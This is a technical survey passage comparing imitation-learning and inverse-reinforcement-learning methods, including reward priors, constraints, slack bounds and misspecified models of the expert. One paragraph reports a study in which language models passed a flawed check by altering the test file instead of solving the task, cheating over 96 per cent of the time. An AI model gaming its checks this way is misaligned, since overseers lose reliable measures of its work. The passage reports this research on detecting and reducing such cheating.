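*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) solves nearly the same problem with neural networks. Its method, SCOPIL, maximises a supplied reward plus entropy while limiting the divergence KL(π_E ‖ π) between the expert's policy π_E and the learner's policy π. This divergence equals the average of −log π(a | s) over the expert's actions, minus the expert's entropy. The learner cannot change the expert's entropy, so limiting the divergence is equivalent to SHAIL's floor on the log-likelihood.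 SCOPIL also subtracts an entropy bonus from the divergence, so a more random policy may depart further from the demonstrations.

SHAIL solves a complete learning problem for each value of λ it tests. SCOPIL adjusts λ during learning, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy stays below. A version with λ fixed at 1.05 avoided violations less effectively.

The roles of the reward and the demonstrations also differ between papers. In SHAIL's driving task, the shaping reward covers general safety and the demonstrations show individual preferences. Papadopoulos and Vouros reward the learner for rolling a marble into a hole quickly, and use demonstrations to show which areas the marble should avoid, which the reward does not cover. With demonstrations from 40 games, their method, SCOPIL, violated these constraints 0.087 times per game, compared with 1.54 for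 a method that infers a cost for forbidden behaviour and 1.99 for a reinforcement learner without demonstrations. However, SCOPIL's task reward was lower, at −13.46 compared with −11.88 and −11.31 for the other two. When the researchers added more forbidden areas, SCOPIL's violations rose to 1.71 per game.

### Imitation with a floor on the reward

If the designer trusts the reward more than the demonstrations, the objective and the constraint can change places. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, maximise a robot's resemblance to the demonstrations, provided that its task value stays above a chosen fraction of the best value found so far. The robot first trains on the task alone to get an initial best value. (The rule needs positive values, since 90 per cent of −10 is −9, which is better than the best.)

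Imitating under a floor on task value suits demonstrations that show a good style under the wrong conditions. Wen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk on stairs and stepping stones using recordings of walking on flat ground. When imitation made up half of a fixed weighted sum, the humanoid failed on this terrain. With the floor instead, it walked almost as well as one trained only on the task and moved more like the recordings. On a robot arm, the learner ignored the demonstrations when the floor was 100 per cent and could follow them fully when it was 80 per cent.

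On a real four-legged robot, mechanical energy use fell from 1,337 to 1,143 joules per episode, but the saving is uncertain because the reported spreads are 515 and 450 joules.

### Rewarding only correct imitation

Developers of language models usually combine reward and divergence from a reference model in a weighted sum, as *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (2025) does. They must decide how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

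*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by multiplying the two signals. A program checks whether an output is correct, for example by running tests on repaired code. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a human wrote the output. The reward is this probability if the output is correct and zero otherwise. The method also keeps a small divergence penalty.

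The discriminator scores complete outputs, whereas SHAIL's likelihood scores one action at a time. In a bug-fixing task, this method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept edits about as small as human ones. Training on correctness alone also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs.

The difference was largest when the check had a flaw. In an arithmetic task, the model could pass by altering the test file instead of solving the problem. Models that first imitated demonstrations and then trained on the flawed check cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a penalty for diverging from the model produced by imitation. Damani and colleagues suggest that a cheating answer can reuse so many familiar pieces of text that the penalty stays small. Their method reduced cheating to 1 per cent, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

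An ideal discriminator scores an output ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is its frequency in the demonstrations and π its frequency among the model's outputs. If the model always cheated and a tenth of the demonstrations did, cheating would score 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, while a correct honest answer would score close to 1. So a behaviour earns less reward as the model overuses it. This protection depends on the demonstrations mostly showing the intended behaviour, and on the discriminator's inputs. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on story length and training became unstable. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better, so the designer's choice of features became another form of prior knowledge.

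## Priors and constraints compared

The value-based prior and SHAIL combine the same two quantities: the log-likelihood L(π) of the demonstrations and the value V(π) of the policy under a reward that the designer supplies. Their objectives are:

- **Value-based prior:** maximise L(π) + αV(π)
- **SHAIL:** maximise V(π) + λ( L(π) − L∗ + δ )

The highest achievable log-likelihood, L∗, and the slack δ do not depend on the policy, so they can be dropped from SHAIL's objective. Dividing the rest by λ gives L(π) + V(π)/λ, which is the value-based objective with α = 1/λ.

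A policy that maximises the value-based objective for some positive α also solves a constrained problem in which the minimum log-likelihood is the policy's own. This holds because any policy that fitted the demonstrations at least as well and had a higher value would also have a higher objective. A solution to a constrained problem does not always maximise the value-based objective, however. In the earlier example with three policies, B is the best policy that meets the limit, but no α makes it the maximiser.

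### What the designer fixes

Syed and Schapire have the designer fix α, the amount of log-likelihood the learner will give up for one more unit of value. Judah and colleagues instead fix the total loss of log-likelihood, and their method adjusts λ until the policy meets that limit.

Rescaling the reward changes the estimate under the value-based prior but not under SHAIL's constraint. If the designer in the two-action example values b at 10 instead of 1, then with four demonstrations and α = 2, the value-based prior lowers the probability of a from 0.63 to 0.14. Under the constraint it stays at 0.69, because λ rises tenfold and cancels the change. The constraint is therefore convenient for designers who can rank outcomes but have no natural unit for them. But it also ignores how strongly the designer prefers b. If b were worth only 0.001 more than a, the constrained learner would still use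 all the slack, whereas the value-based prior would barely change the estimate.

### How the methods respond to more data

With SHAIL's default slack of 0.01 per demonstrated pair, and n demonstrations of which three quarters chose a, the constraint in the two-action example is

n [ 0.75 log(0.75/p) + 0.25 log(0.25/(1 − p)) ] ≤ 0.01n.

The n cancels, so the lowest permitted probability of a is p = 0.686 for any amount of data. The equivalent α is n(0.75/p − 0.25/(1 − p)), or about 0.3n. The table compares this rule with three others. Each cell gives the probability of a, followed by the equivalent α.

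| What the designer fixes | 4 demonstrations | 40 demonstrations | 400 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.19 | 0.69 (1.2) | 0.74 (1.2) | 0.75 (1.2) |
| Slack of 0.01 per pair | 0.69 (1.2) | 0.69 (11.9) | 0.69 (119) |
| Total slack of 0.04 | 0.69 (1.2) | 0.73 (4.0) | 0.74 (12.9) |
| Total slack of 1.92 | 0.28 (9.4) | 0.60 (25) | 0.71 (85) |

The distance from the observed frequency shrinks roughly as 1/n with a fixed α and as 1/√n with a fixed total slack, but it does not shrink with a fixed slack per pair. An α that grows with the number of demonstrations is not a prior in the Bayesian sense, because it depends on the data.

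The last row uses a standard statistical threshold. For one unknown probability and a reasonably large sample, the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. SHAIL's default slack reaches 1.92 at 192 demonstrations. With four demonstrations, it rules out a policy that chooses by flipping a fair coin, although the data are only 1.7 times as probable under the best fit. With 400, it permits a policy under which the data are 55 times less probable than under the best fit. In states the expert visited, the default therefore lets the designer's knowledge change the policy too little when data are scarce and too much when they are plentiful.

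These figures are exact solutions of the constrained problem, which SHAIL's search may not reach. The published search starts at λ = 1 and, if that value meets the limit, never tries a value below 0.5. With 40 demonstrations, the exact solution needs λ ≈ 0.08, so the search would stop near 0.5 and return a probability of about 0.74. In this example, the lower bound of 0.5 on λ caps α at 2, which happens to restore convergence. A larger reward would need a larger λ, and convergence could fail again.

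### A slack that lets the learner converge

Judah and colleagues want the learner to converge to the expert even with a wrong shaping reward, and ideally almost as fast as without one. Their theorem does not establish this for SHAIL, because it allows no slack.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a bound that allows for slack. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's, and its log-likelihood on N independent trajectories is within εN of the maximum. With probability at least 1 − η, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories is at most

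(6/N) log(2|Π|/η) + 2ε.

More data reduce the first term but not the second. Episodes in SHAIL's driving task last 200 steps, so a slack of 0.01 per step gives ε = 2. The second term is then 4, which exceeds the largest possible distance, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A simple case shows that the error can persist, which an upper bound cannot show. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the default slack still lets the learner take that action with a probability of only 0.99. A learner that did this in every state would match the expert throughout a 200-step episode only 13 per cent of the time.

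To restore convergence, the total slack must grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. A lemma in *Learning When to Stop* shows that a constant total is enough. If the total slack is S, the squared distance (here scaled to a maximum of 1) is at most

( S/2 + log(2|Π|/η) ) / N

with probability at least 1 − η. With a million policies and η = 0.05, the logarithm is 17.5. Setting S to 17.5 makes the bound only 50 per cent larger than it would be with no slack. It still shrinks as 1/N, the rate that *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives for ordinary cloning. This choice would therefore meet both parts of Judah and colleagues' aim.

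The slack also has to be large enough to keep the expert's policy among the candidates. Otherwise the learner might choose a policy with a lower shaping value than the expert's, which the proof of Judah and colleagues' theorem rules out. For example, an expert who chooses action a 60 per cent of the time could easily choose it three times out of four, but SHAIL's default slack would then exclude the expert's true policy. A total slack of log(2|Π|/η) keeps the expert's policy in the set with high probability.

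When policies have continuous parameters, Π is infinite, so theorists replace its size with the number of policies needed to approximate the whole set. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a similar construction for probability models, with a finer approximation as data accumulate. For ordinary parametric models, the slack then grows with the logarithm of the sample size, which is still slow enough for convergence.

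Reinforcement learning has a similar pair of methods for estimating an unknown environment. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) uses a constraint. The agent considers only models that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and acts on whichever of them allows the highest reward. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) studies a weighted version that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982. It adds α times the highest reward achievable under each model to that model's log-likelihood. The weight α must grow without limit, so that the agent keeps trying actions it may have underrated, but more slowly than the amount of data, so that the estimates remain consistent. Mete and colleagues let it grow logarithmically.

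An imitator has no such reason to increase α, because its choices do not determine what it observes. It also cannot correct overly optimistic estimates by trying actions, unless it can act in the environment. This matters for the version of the value-based prior that estimates transitions, because that version favours optimistic estimates.

### When the reward should keep its influence

A designer may want the reward to keep its influence if the demonstrations have faults that more data will not remove. For example, human drivers sometimes follow too closely, and recording more of them will only measure this habit more precisely. A fixed slack per pair then allows a lasting correction, but the learner no longer aims to match the expert exactly.

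Designers can make this choice without noticing it. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained driving policies at Waymo by maximising

expected reward + λ × (average log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions).

This objective resembles SHAIL's but averages the log-likelihood instead of summing it. Multiplying it by n/λ gives the value-based objective with α = n/λ. A fixed λ therefore gives the reward the same influence after a million demonstrated actions as after a thousand, provided the action frequencies stay the same. In the two-action example, λ = 3.35 would keep the probability of a at 0.69.

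### Reward priors, value-based priors and constraints

| | Reward prior | Value-based prior | Constraint, as in SHAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong prior knowledge** | Data correct errors that affect the observed choices, but not errors that leave them unchanged | Error fades in states the expert visits often and has its full effect in states it never visits | Slack limits the error on demonstrated actions, but a fixed slack per pair never removes it |
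| **Dynamics** | Transition probabilities, or recorded transitions in some newer methods | Transition probabilities, or joint estimates that tend to be optimistic | A simulator |
| **Uncertainty** | A distribution over rewards, if the method keeps the full posterior | None in the original method, which returns one policy | None; returns one policy |
| **New environment** | Can plan again with the inferred reward, but the prior affects the result | Does not infer a reward; the supplied one stays as it was | Does not infer a reward; the supplied one stays as it was |
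| **Scale** | Atari games from screen images | Mazes with 900 cells in the original tests | Simulated driving with linear policies; later related methods use neural networks |

A reward prior that links similar states and SHAIL's shared policy parameters can both extend evidence from demonstrated states to states without demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's algorithm links states only through the values of later decisions.

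Many older methods have the weakness of needing a model of the environment. Viano and colleagues note that classical methods for matching an expert's performance assumed perfect knowledge of the transitions and a known family of rewards. They also describe a cautious alternative from another 2007 paper by Syed and Schapire. This method estimates transitions only for state-action pairs the expert visited often and treats all others as leading to a dead state. Combining this rule with a value-based prior would counter the prior's optimism, but it would also discourage the learner from using good routes that the expert rarely took.

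A constraint could give a rough measure of uncertainty if the designer chose its slack statistically. After four demonstrations, a total slack of 1.92 permits any probability of a between 0.28 and 0.98. The designer could then report how much the permitted policies differ. The set of permitted policies would not be a posterior distribution, because it does not indicate which policies are more probable.

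Neither policy-based method is well suited to environments where actions have new effects. In the reversed world, for example, pressing "right" moves the agent left. If the learner keeps the old demonstrations, the likelihood term favours pressing "right" in the states they cover. If it drops them, it has only the supplied reward and nothing from the expert. A reward prior at least allows the learner to infer that the expert wanted to reach a particular cell.

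Bayesian IRL can now handle larger problems than in 2014, when Judah and colleagues wrote that it had been applied only to problems with up to 1,000 states. QVIRL, for example, learns from screen images. Lu and colleagues showed that the weighted objective behind the value-based prior also works with neural networks, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving. They rewarded the car only for keeping away from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. The car collided or left the road in 2.59 per cent of the hardest simulated scenarios when cloning and reinforcement learning were combined, compared with 5.79 per cent for cloning alone and 4.33 per cent for reinforcement learning alone.

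Across all scenarios, however, the car trained with the combined method covered only 87.6 per cent of the human drivers' distance, compared with 98.1 per cent for cloning. The reward did not include progress, and adding a small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety. MGAIL, an imitation method, also failed slightly less often than the combined method across all scenarios (2.45 against 2.81 per cent). Lu and colleagues chose the balance between reward and imitation heuristically and left explicit safety constraints to future work. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) later combined imitation with safety constraints and tested the result in simulation and on real roads.

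### Missing comparisons

Judah and colleagues did not test the value-based prior because its original algorithm does not scale to their tasks. But SHAIL maximises a value-based objective for each new λ, using policies that do scale. They could have made the comparison by running this inner step at several fixed values of λ. Their two baselines, pure imitation (α = 0) and pure reinforcement learning (α = ∞), cover only the extremes.

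No later paper seems to have compared the two directly. The closest test is in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which compared a constraint limiting departures from the demonstrations with a penalty for them. Each learner had one imperfect demonstration and a sparse reward on six simulated control tasks. The methods performed similarly on simple tasks, but the constraint did much better on several harder ones. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the constrained learner achieved a return of 2,646, compared with −3,711 for a fixed penalty and −117 for a penalty that weakened during training. The demonstration had a return of 1,942.

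These results may not carry over to SHAIL, because Jing and colleagues treat the reward as correct and the demonstrations as fallible. Their constraint stops affecting the learner once its behaviour is close enough to the demonstrations, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the learner to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. They also loosened the limit during training, which helped the learner surpass the demonstrator.

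A comparison with reward priors is also missing, since neither rival method in Syed and Schapire's tests infers a reward. A fair test would have to give both methods equally strong versions of the same belief, but there is no standard way to convert between α and the variance of a reward prior. In the two-action example, a Gaussian prior that favours b by 1, with unit variance for each reward, predicts a with probability 0.58 after four demonstrations and 0.73 after 40. The value-based prior with α = 2 gives 0.63 and 0.74, but a different variance or α could reverse the order.

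## What the methods assume about the expert

A learner that infers rewards relies on both a prior over rewards and a model of how the expert's goals lead to actions. If the model is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong rewards even with a good prior, and more demonstrations may not correct the mistake.

### Fixed goals and known errors

Bayesian IRL, as Ramachandran and Amir formulated it, assumes that the expert

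- pursues one fixed reward function
- follows a stationary policy, with the same action probabilities on every visit to a state
- already knows how to act, so none of the actions are experiments
- errs in a known way, with a known β
- plans with the same transition probabilities, discount factor and available actions as the learner's own model.

People violate all of these assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 once it is available immediately. Nobody with a fixed reward and a constant discount factor would switch. A beginner's experiments can look like preferences. An expert may turn left only because the door on the right is locked, and a learner that assumes the door is open will infer a preference for the left. *Choice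 Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), it can be catastrophic.

Methods that estimate a policy directly need fewer assumptions. Syed and Schapire's learner allows a different policy at each time step and requires no theory of why the expert errs. Its prior assumes that the expert does fairly well under the modelling reward, but the prior still helped when simulated experts earned only about 80 per cent of the optimal value. Where demonstrations are plentiful, such a learner also copies the expert's mistakes.

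### Three models of behaviour

Most IRL methods use one of the three models of the expert that Lazzati and Metelli consider. The expert always takes a best action (optimal), maximises reward plus λ times entropy (soft-optimal, also called maximum causal entropy), or samples actions from a softmax of the optimal Q-values with inverse temperature β (Boltzmann-rational). For a single decision, the soft-optimal and Boltzmann models agree if β = 1/λ. They can differ when there are later decisions, because a soft-optimal expert also values the entropy of its later choices. Suppose that going left ends the task with a reward of 1, and going right leads to a second choice between two actions worth 0.5 each. With β = λ = 1 and no discounting, an optimal expert always goes left, and a Boltzmann-rational expert goes right with probability 0.38. A soft-optimal expert goes right with probability 0.55,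 because the entropy of the second choice adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the value of going right, making it 1.19.

A learner that assumes the wrong model of the expert can therefore get a preference backwards. If it watches the soft-optimal expert but assumes Boltzmann rationality, it infers that going right is worth 0.19 more than going left, when going right actually earns 0.5 less. If it assumes an optimal expert, it must conclude that the two are equally good, since the expert does both.

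### What a wrong β does

The Boltzmann likelihood depends only on β times the rewards, so the demonstrations cannot determine β and the scale of the rewards separately. If the expert's true β is 1 and the learner assumes 2, every inferred reward difference is half as large as it should be, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

A prior changes this, because it expresses beliefs about rewards on a fixed scale. The table shows the estimated gap r(a) − r(b) in the two-action example, where the priors are Gaussian with variance 1 for each reward. The last column gives the predicted probability of a under the prior that favours b.

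| Assumed β | Gap from the data alone | Gap with a prior mean of 0 | Gap with a prior that favours b by 1 | Predicted probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.49 | 0.37 | −0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

With a low β, the learner treats the expert's choices as mostly noise and relies on the prior. When β is below 0.5, it rates b above a, even though the expert usually chose a. With a high β, a small reward gap is enough to explain the choices, so the estimate can stay closer to the prior, and the prior has little effect on the prediction.

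After 400 demonstrations in the same proportions, the learner prefers a for all five values of β, but its estimate of the gap still ranges from about 4.6 to 0.22. This difference matters when the learner weighs the inferred reward against something with a known value. If action a later carries a penalty of 1, a learner that assumed β = 0.2 will still choose it, while one that assumed β = 5 will not. With a prior on β, like the one Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used, the learner is less certain of the scale but still cannot identify it from choices alone.

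### Which wrong models still work

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model of the expert are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. Their learner finds a reward that would explain the observed policy if its model of the expert were right. They checked whether this reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, or at least has the same optimal policies.

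| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong entropy weight λ | No simple description |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any error, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |

The Boltzmann model is the least sensitive to wrong assumptions about the expert. If an expert takes the best action 60 per cent of the time and chooses evenly among the others, the softmax is wrong but the learner still finds the right optimal policy. The soft-optimal expert in the earlier example does not meet this condition, because it goes right more often than left.

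None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and the expert's is 0.9. The learner cannot tell its inferred reward apart from the same reward plus the potential-based shaping term 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any potential Φ. Under the expert's discount factor, this term equals ordinary shaping plus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, each visit to that state earns an extra 10, which could easily change the best policy.

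In 2024, Skalse and Abate measured how large such errors can be. To compare two rewards, they remove from each the parts that do not affect how policies rank, then scale what is left to length 1. The distance between the results is 0 if the two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. If behaviour depends continuously on the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

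The measure exaggerates some errors. In the two-action example with β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses a with probability 0.5025 if a is worth 0.01 more than b, and 0.4975 if it is worth 0.01 less. The policies are almost the same, but the distance between the rewards is 1, even though choosing the wrong action loses only 0.01 of reward. The result for discount factors also relies on arbitrarily large potentials. If the designer knows that no potential exceeds 1, the leftover bonus is at most 0.01 per step. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is not excluded. A well-chosen reward prior could help in the same way.

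### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, partly because it assumes that the data identify a single reward, with parameters θ. It measures the error in the human model by the divergence between the expert's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

When actions are continuous, an expert almost identical to the assumed one can, in the worst case, lead the learner to a reward error more than half as large as the largest possible one. The expert constructed to show this differs from the assumed one only in the probabilities of actions within tiny intervals around the exact actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ in this way.

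To rule out such cases, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Then

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

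For particular biases, they also bound the divergence itself. If the model and the expert use discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, it is at most

2|A| Rmax |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With five actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 9. A model could stay within this limit while giving a probability of about 0.0001 to the action an expert always takes, so the formula guarantees very little here.

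The experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the model of the expert led to small errors in the inferred reward. This held in small grids, where simulated experts underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards. It also held in a Lunar Lander game, where some simulated experts misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning, which violates the assumption that the expert does not explore. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. The inferred reward became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the players' actual behaviour.

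But the learner had to infer only one number in each test, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The designers supplied the rest of the reward, so the inferred reward could not contain large, undetected potentials. The tests are therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's results, and they suggest that an imperfect model of the expert can be good enough when prior knowledge has narrowed the reward to a few unknowns.

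### Noise, bias and teaching

More data helps the learner see past an expert's errors if they are random and the better action is still the most common, but not if a systematic bias keeps repeating the same error. If an expert in the two-action example wants b but chooses a three times out of four out of habit, then after 400 choices the data are more than 10²² times as probable under the best-fitting reward as under any reward that favours b. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model therefore becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the expert prefers a.

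Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A learning algorithm that accounts for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An algorithm that accounts only for random errors can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

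*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted expert in a grid. The expert looks at most four steps ahead, so it walks to a nearby reward and misses a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. On random decision problems and in a driving simulator, assuming Boltzmann rationality by default did far more harm than the expert's biases did when the learner modeled them correctly. According to Hong and colleagues, the same researchers found that an expert with a known bias can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one.

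Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution allows for consistent mistakes, but it assumes the reward is known. If the reward is unknown, the same behaviour could come from a consistent mistake or an unusual preference.

An expert who is deliberately teaching departs from the optimal policy to convey information. A teacher who would normally choose a three times out of four might choose it all four times to make the lesson clear. With standard normal priors and β = 1, this raises the estimated gap between a and the alternative from 0.68 to 1.48. A teacher might also walk up to a hazard and turn back to point it out, and an ordinary IRL method could infer from this that the teacher is attracted to the hazard. The teacher's policy is also not stationary, since a teacher has little reason to repeat a lesson. A learner that models the teacher's aims could draw further conclusions, for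 example from what the teacher chose to leave out.

### One policy, many explanations

A learner might try to infer the expert's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even with a preference for simple explanations:

1. A planner p turns a reward R into a policy, so π = p(R). The planner contains all of the expert's skill and biases.
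2. Behaviour reveals only π. Even a learner that knows π in every state can rule out only the pairs (p, R) that would produce a different policy.
3. Every reward is part of some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Observing the expert in more environments need not help, since π can already cover all of them.
4. A simplicity prior favours pairs that a short program can describe. Any program for a pair that fits also gives π with one more instruction, which applies p to R. Describing π therefore takes hardly more than describing the simplest pair.
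5. Some absurd pairs take hardly more than π. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that maximises the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it also specifies which of the expert's actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

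A simplicity prior would therefore favour the absurd pairs over the reasonable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every pair (p, R) has an opposite that is about as simple. If p produces π from R, a planner that reverses the sign of its input and then applies p produces π from −R. In the two-action example, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 and a gap of 1.10 in favour of a behaves like one with β = −1 and a gap of 1.10 in favour of b. If the learner considers R and −R equally probable, they average to zero, and the learner has no reason to prefer any policy.

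Step 6 is a conjecture. The argument for it is that judgements of rationality contain details that behaviour doesn't determine. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Steps 4 and 5 depend on the programming language, since an artificial language could give the reasonable pair a very short name. The result about opposite rewards is harder to avoid because it doesn't need step 6, only a language in which reversing a sign takes little code. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, counting running time as part of complexity doesn't remove the problem.

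*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for making predictions, but that the same is not true of preferences. The difference between R and −R matters when a learner plans with the reward in a new environment, because the two rewards lead to opposite policies. A learner that only imitates the expert can ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, if nothing is known about the planner, every policy the learner could follow has at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the expert's behaviour.

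### Ways to separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions. Standard IRL makes one too, since a positive β implies that the expert tends to choose better actions. This excludes the opposite reward in the two-action example but does not help with the student's deadline. Designers cannot confirm a normative assumption from observations alone, and those from different cultures may choose different ones.

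Evidence about how the expert reaches a decision might also help the learner infer what the expert wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and Bob is playing confidently. If she wants to win money and judges her chances by the cards, she calls. If she wants Bob to win and judges his hand by his confidence, she also calls. The process that produced her action would show whether she looked at the cards or at Bob. To use this evidence, the learner must know what each part of that process represents, and a human brain lacks the helpful variable names that a program may have.

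Shah and colleagues tried to learn an expert's biases from data. They assume that the expert plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the designer knows the expert's reward in some of the tasks or that the expert is close to optimal. A neural network models the expert's planning. When some rewards are known, they first train the network to reproduce the expert's policies in those tasks, then hold it fixed and search for the rewards that explain the policies in the remaining tasks. When no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

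They tested both versions on 14 × 14 grids with twelve simulated experts and 8,000 demonstrations. In the first version, 7,000 of the demonstrations came with known rewards. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a learner earned by planning with the inferred rewards. "Naive" experts do not foresee that a nearby reward will tempt them, and "overconfident" ones underestimate the risk of slipping. In the last column, an exact planner that does not account for biases replaces the network.

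| Expert | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns from known rewards | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
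| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average result. But the exact planner did better for all six experts without noise, including the biased ones, because the network's approximate planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. The exact planner usually failed when the experts' choices were noisy. The task may make biases look less harmful than they are, since a learner that identifies the best location can go there and stay.

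The version without known rewards averaged 86.4 per cent. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the average fell to 2.6 per cent. The method therefore depended on the assumption that the expert is nearly optimal, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The experiments involved no human experts, and people may have different biases in different tasks.

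### Learning without an optimal expert

A designer can state how badly experts might perform instead of modelling how they err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and a declared limit εₖ on how much value demonstrator k loses compared with the best policy. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which gives the limits a fixed scale. The feasible set contains every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so standard linear programming can search the set.

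In the two-action example, suppose a demonstrator chooses a with probability 0.75 and loses at most 0.1. If a is better by g, the demonstrator loses 0.25g, so g can be at most 0.4. If b is better by g, the loss is 0.75g, so g can be at most 0.13. Adding a second demonstrator who chooses a with probability 0.95 and loses at most 0.05 means b can be better by at most 0.05. The two actions could still have equal rewards, in which case neither demonstrator loses anything. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average advantage over a baseline policy that the designer believes is worse. With a coin flip as the baseline, this reward makes a better by 0.4.

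They prove that the feasible set never grows when a demonstrator is added. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on other pairs. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.2, a limit below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks, although a higher limit may also shrink it.

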